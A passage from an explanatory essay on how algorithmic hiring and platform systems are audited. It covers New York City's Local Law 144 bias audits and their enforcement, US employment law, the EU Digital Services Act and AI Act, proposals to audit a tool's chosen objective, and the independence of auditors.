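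The earlier search found 13 distinct reports with 386 impact ratios, 96 per cent of them above 0.8, which made it seem that nearly all tools satisfied the four-fifths rule. Gerchick and colleagues found that 53 per cent of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two findings are compatible because each report in the earlier search had about 30 ratios on average, so even a 4 per cent share of low ratios amounts to an average of roughly one per report. Employers with worse results may also have kept them private, so neither figure is a reliable estimate for hiring tools in general.

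Missing data make the published ratios less certain than they look. In 83 per cent of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and *x* applicants are of unknown group, the group's true selection rate lies between

*s* / (*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*a* + *x*).

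Both limits assume that all the unknown applicants belong to this group. The lower limit assumes that the tool rejected them all, and the upper limit that it selected them all. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, and another 50 applicants did not state their sex. The published ratio for women is 0.90. If the men's rate stays at 50 per cent, the true ratio could be between 0.60 and 1.27.

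By this method, the true value of 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers recognise that the applicants whose group is unknown probably don't all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants were spread across groups in the same proportions as the other applicants, the figure fell to 28 per cent. The law doesn't require auditors to report how many applicants of unknown group the tool selected, but reporting this could narrow the range.

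About 16 per cent of the audit reports used test data instead of real hiring records, which the rules allow when an employer has too few records. One audit generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Such scores tend to produce similar results for every group, however the tool treats real people.

The rules also let an auditor pool records from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can therefore post an audit that contains little or none of its own data. Several companies that used HireVue's video-interview software, including JetBlue and Pfizer, published figures that seemed to come from the same analyses.

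The law does not require auditors to name the job a tool is used for, and Gerchick and colleagues could not identify it in 62 per cent of audits. This omission matters most for judging the tool's objective, because nobody can assess whether a tool measures what a job requires without knowing what the job is.

### Enforcement

Until recently the city did little to enforce the law. In June 2025 Vilda Vera Mayuga, then head of the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, told the City Council that her agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the work. She said it had received few complaints and was taking an "education-first approach" (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

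The small number of complaints was poor evidence that employers were complying. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75 per cent never reached the department. The department had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

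Nelson Mullins' *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) adds that the department did not consistently use the technical help available from the city's Office of Technology and Innovation to decide whether a tool fell under the law. The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly and, where appropriate, to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools.

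The department now has more capacity to do this. Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became its commissioner at the start of 2026. In *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (2026), he told the council in May that the department was authorised to employ a record 561 people, though it then employed 409. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reported in November that the department had a new Research and Analytics Division and that algorithmic decision-making was among its priorities.

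There is little sign yet of enforcement cases under Local Law 144. Gerchick and colleagues knew of none when they wrote, and Levine's May testimony listed cases against delivery apps, restaurants and a car dealer but none about hiring tools. Stricter enforcement would produce more audits and more accurate calculations, but it would not reveal whether a tool predicts the wrong thing, because an employer can meet every requirement without saying what the tool predicts.

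Other American states have not required audits of the objective either. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and from using postcodes as a proxy for protected groups. A Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027 will require employers to tell applicants a tool's purpose and what data it analyses. Nelson Mullins notes that Connecticut does not require bias audits, and that Illinois's draft rules also emphasise notices over audits. A notice of purpose could be useful, but an employer could give the purpose as "to assess your suitability for this role" without revealing the target variable.

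### What older employment law asks

American civil rights law has examined the objectives of hiring tests for decades. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, an employer whose test disproportionately excludes a protected group must show that the test is job-related and consistent with business necessity. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) describes the question for any screening device as "does it actually measure what the job requires?" Burrows formerly chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces this law.

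An employer can answer with a validation study, which might compare applicants' test scores with their later performance at work. A good study of the three tools for choosing technicians would expose the two bad ones. A study would be less reliable if the company measured performance by managers' ratings and the managers also preferred polished writers.

This law is a weak check on objectives because a company has to justify its tool only after someone shows a disparity. The tool that rewards polished writing selects men and women at the same rate, so nobody could use a gap between the sexes to make the company justify it. Somebody must also bring a case, and Burrows writes that the Trump administration is attacking the protection itself. New York could remove the first limitation by requiring every audit to include evidence that the tool predicts job performance, whatever the impact ratio.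 Employers would find this harder than dividing one rate by another, but collecting such evidence is an established practice and requires no new theory of what an objective should be.

### The EU's rules for platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires more of the largest online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 34, a platform must assess at least once a year whether its service endangers things such as fundamental rights, elections and people's mental well-being. It must consider how its recommender system, the software that chooses what users see, contributes to these risks. Article 35 requires the platform to reduce the risks, if necessary by changing the algorithm. Under Article 37, an outside auditor checks every year whether the platform has met these and other obligations.

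This brings the objective into the audit indirectly. For example, an auditor could ask whether X had assessed how giving a predicted reply ten times the weight of a predicted like affects political hostility. Under Article 27, platforms must also tell users the main criteria behind their recommendations and why some criteria count more than others.

But the auditor begins with the company's own assessment. The Act does not require the platform to try a feed with a different objective and publish the comparison, so an auditor could find the risk assessment thorough without learning whether another objective would have done less harm. The Act also focuses on harm to society, so a feed that wastes its users' time without causing such harm might comply despite having a poor objective.

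Under Article 40, outside researchers approved by a national regulator can also obtain internal data to study the same risks. That data could help answer questions that studies like Milli and colleagues' could not answer from about 20 tweets per person. But researchers still cannot make a platform change its ranking to see what happens.

### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act covers more of the systems that make decisions about individuals. It classes tools for hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits as high-risk, with some exceptions, and its requirements on objectives are unusually explicit. The technical documentation listed in Annex IV, which the company providing a system must prepare, includes what the system is "designed to optimise for" and the reasons for key design choices. Article 10 requires the company to state its assumptions about what its data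 are "supposed to measure and represent". Under these rules, the makers of a health-cost algorithm would have had to document that they were using cost to represent need.

The Act does less to ensure that anyone outside the company reads the stated objective. For hiring, credit and benefits tools, the company normally carries out the required conformity assessment itself, without an outside auditor. It must show the documentation to the authorities if they ask, but need not publish it. A company could therefore meet the documentation requirement by accurately recording a poor objective, unless a regulator reads the file and objects.

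Public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to score credit or price life and health insurance must also assess the effects of their high-risk systems on fundamental rights. A city that screened welfare applicants would have to do this, but most private employers would not. The assessment must describe how the organisation will use the system, whom it could harm and how people can complain, but it does not have to compare alternative objectives. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) points out that the Act encourages organisations to involve affected people only "where appropriate".

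None of this has had much chance to work yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for uses such as hiring until December 2027 at the latest. Ragnedda and Ruiu report that a political agreement has since postponed the requirements while officials finish the standards and guidance. Until then, companies have no settled technical standard for how thoroughly to examine their data for bias.

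### Should auditors examine the choice of objective?

Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that an audit that begins after an organisation has chosen its objective may certify an unfair policy. They call this "bias laundering", and it can happen without anyone intending to deceive. The organisation turns a political choice about what to predict into a technical target, the auditor measures performance against that target, and the public is given a result that carries the auditor's authority.

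As a remedy, they propose adding a "power test" to existing assessments and procurement reviews. The auditor would establish who chose the objective, which alternatives they considered, why they decided to use AI and what would happen without it. The auditor would also name each proxy and explain why it represents the goal, then ask who controls the data and the model, who gains and who bears the errors, and whether people can get a bad decision corrected.

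The questions about alternatives address the failures described in earlier sections. Amsterdam would have had to explain why it was looking for suspicious applications instead of people who were missing out on benefits. But Ragnedda and Ruiu overstate what a better label alone would have achieved in American hospitals. The figure they cite, 46.5 per cent Black patients, comes from the simulation that relied on patients' later illnesses. Only 26.7 per cent of the patients selected by the model that Obermeyer's team trained on chronic conditions were Black.

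An obvious objection to comparing objectives is the cost, since it can mean collecting new outcome data and training more models, and small organisations have neither the staff nor the records. In *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, Tomkowitz (2026) similarly argues for the US Chamber of Commerce that a package of other New York City AI bills could impose heavy burdens without matching benefits for consumers. Comparing objectives would be much less expensive if the duty were on the company that builds the tool, which could compare targets once for all its customers. But Local Law 144 puts its duties on employers. According to *Null Compliance*, most employers that use these tools lease them, and neither they nor their auditors typically have access to the training data or the model's workings.

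Tomkowitz also argues that regulators should set clear, objective standards before they enforce anything. This is a stronger objection to auditing objectives than to auditing selection rates, because no formula gives the right objective. Even the impact ratio, which has a formula, has proved hard to apply consistently. Its denominator is always the highest rate, so it can't exceed 1, yet Gerchick and colleagues found ratios above 1 in 54 per cent of audits. Auditors would surely disagree more about whether an objective is "legitimate".

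An audit can avoid most of that disagreement by checking facts about the choice of target variable. The auditor can check whether the organisation named its target, whether it tested at least one other, and how that changed the list of people selected. She can also check who approved the choice and whether the scores predict an outcome that the builders did not train on. Competent auditors should agree on these facts. A benefit office that had never considered predicting anything except recorded overpayments would have to disclose that publicly.

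That also helps with the worry that auditors would be making policy. An accounting firm has no authority to decide whether a city should spend more effort catching fraud or finding people who are entitled to help. If it approved the city's aim, officials could cite the approval to end the argument, as Australian ministers cited the Ombudsman's report on Robodebt. The power test would then become another kind of bias laundering. It is better for the auditor to report the alternatives and their consequences, and for a council, regulator or court to decide. For a private employer, there may be no such body unless somebody sues.

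Organisations may still treat the questions as paperwork. A company can list two alternatives that it never seriously considered and give a plausible reason for rejecting each. Requiring results for the alternatives would make this harder, because the company would have to train the models and show whom they select.

### Who pays the auditor?

Under Local Law 144, the employer chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor must have no financial stake in the employer or in the outcome of the audit, but the audit fee does not count as a financial stake. An auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to please the employer, and an employer that expects a bad result can try another firm.

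The published audits suggest this problem but don't prove it. Three firms, Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI, produced 56 per cent of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. One auditor stated whether each tool had "passed" various standards, even when most applicants' race or sex was unknown. The researchers found no published audit in which this auditor said a tool had failed. The auditor may have been lenient, or its clients may have chosen not to publish failed audits.

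The Digital Services Act also makes the platform pay for its audit, but with stricter safeguards. In the 12 months before the audit and the 12 months after it, the auditor may not sell the platform other services related to the matters under audit. It also may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and its fee cannot depend on the result. These rules remove some conflicts of interest, though the platform still chooses its auditor. Gerchick and colleagues suggest licensing auditors, preventing companies from seeking out an auditor who will give a favourable opinion, and rewarding people who find bias, much as software companies pay for reports of security flaws. A regulator could also assign auditors and pay them from a levy on the companies, but it would have to run the scheme and resist pressure from the companies covered.

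Independence would matter even more if audits covered the choice of objective. An auditor can defend an impact ratio of 0.72 with arithmetic, but reporting that a client never tested an obvious alternative means criticising the product's basic design, and the wording of that criticism is easier to soften. Researchers without a contract, like the team that found the hospital algorithm's mistake, have no client relationship to protect, but Local Law 144 gives them only the summaries that employers choose to post.
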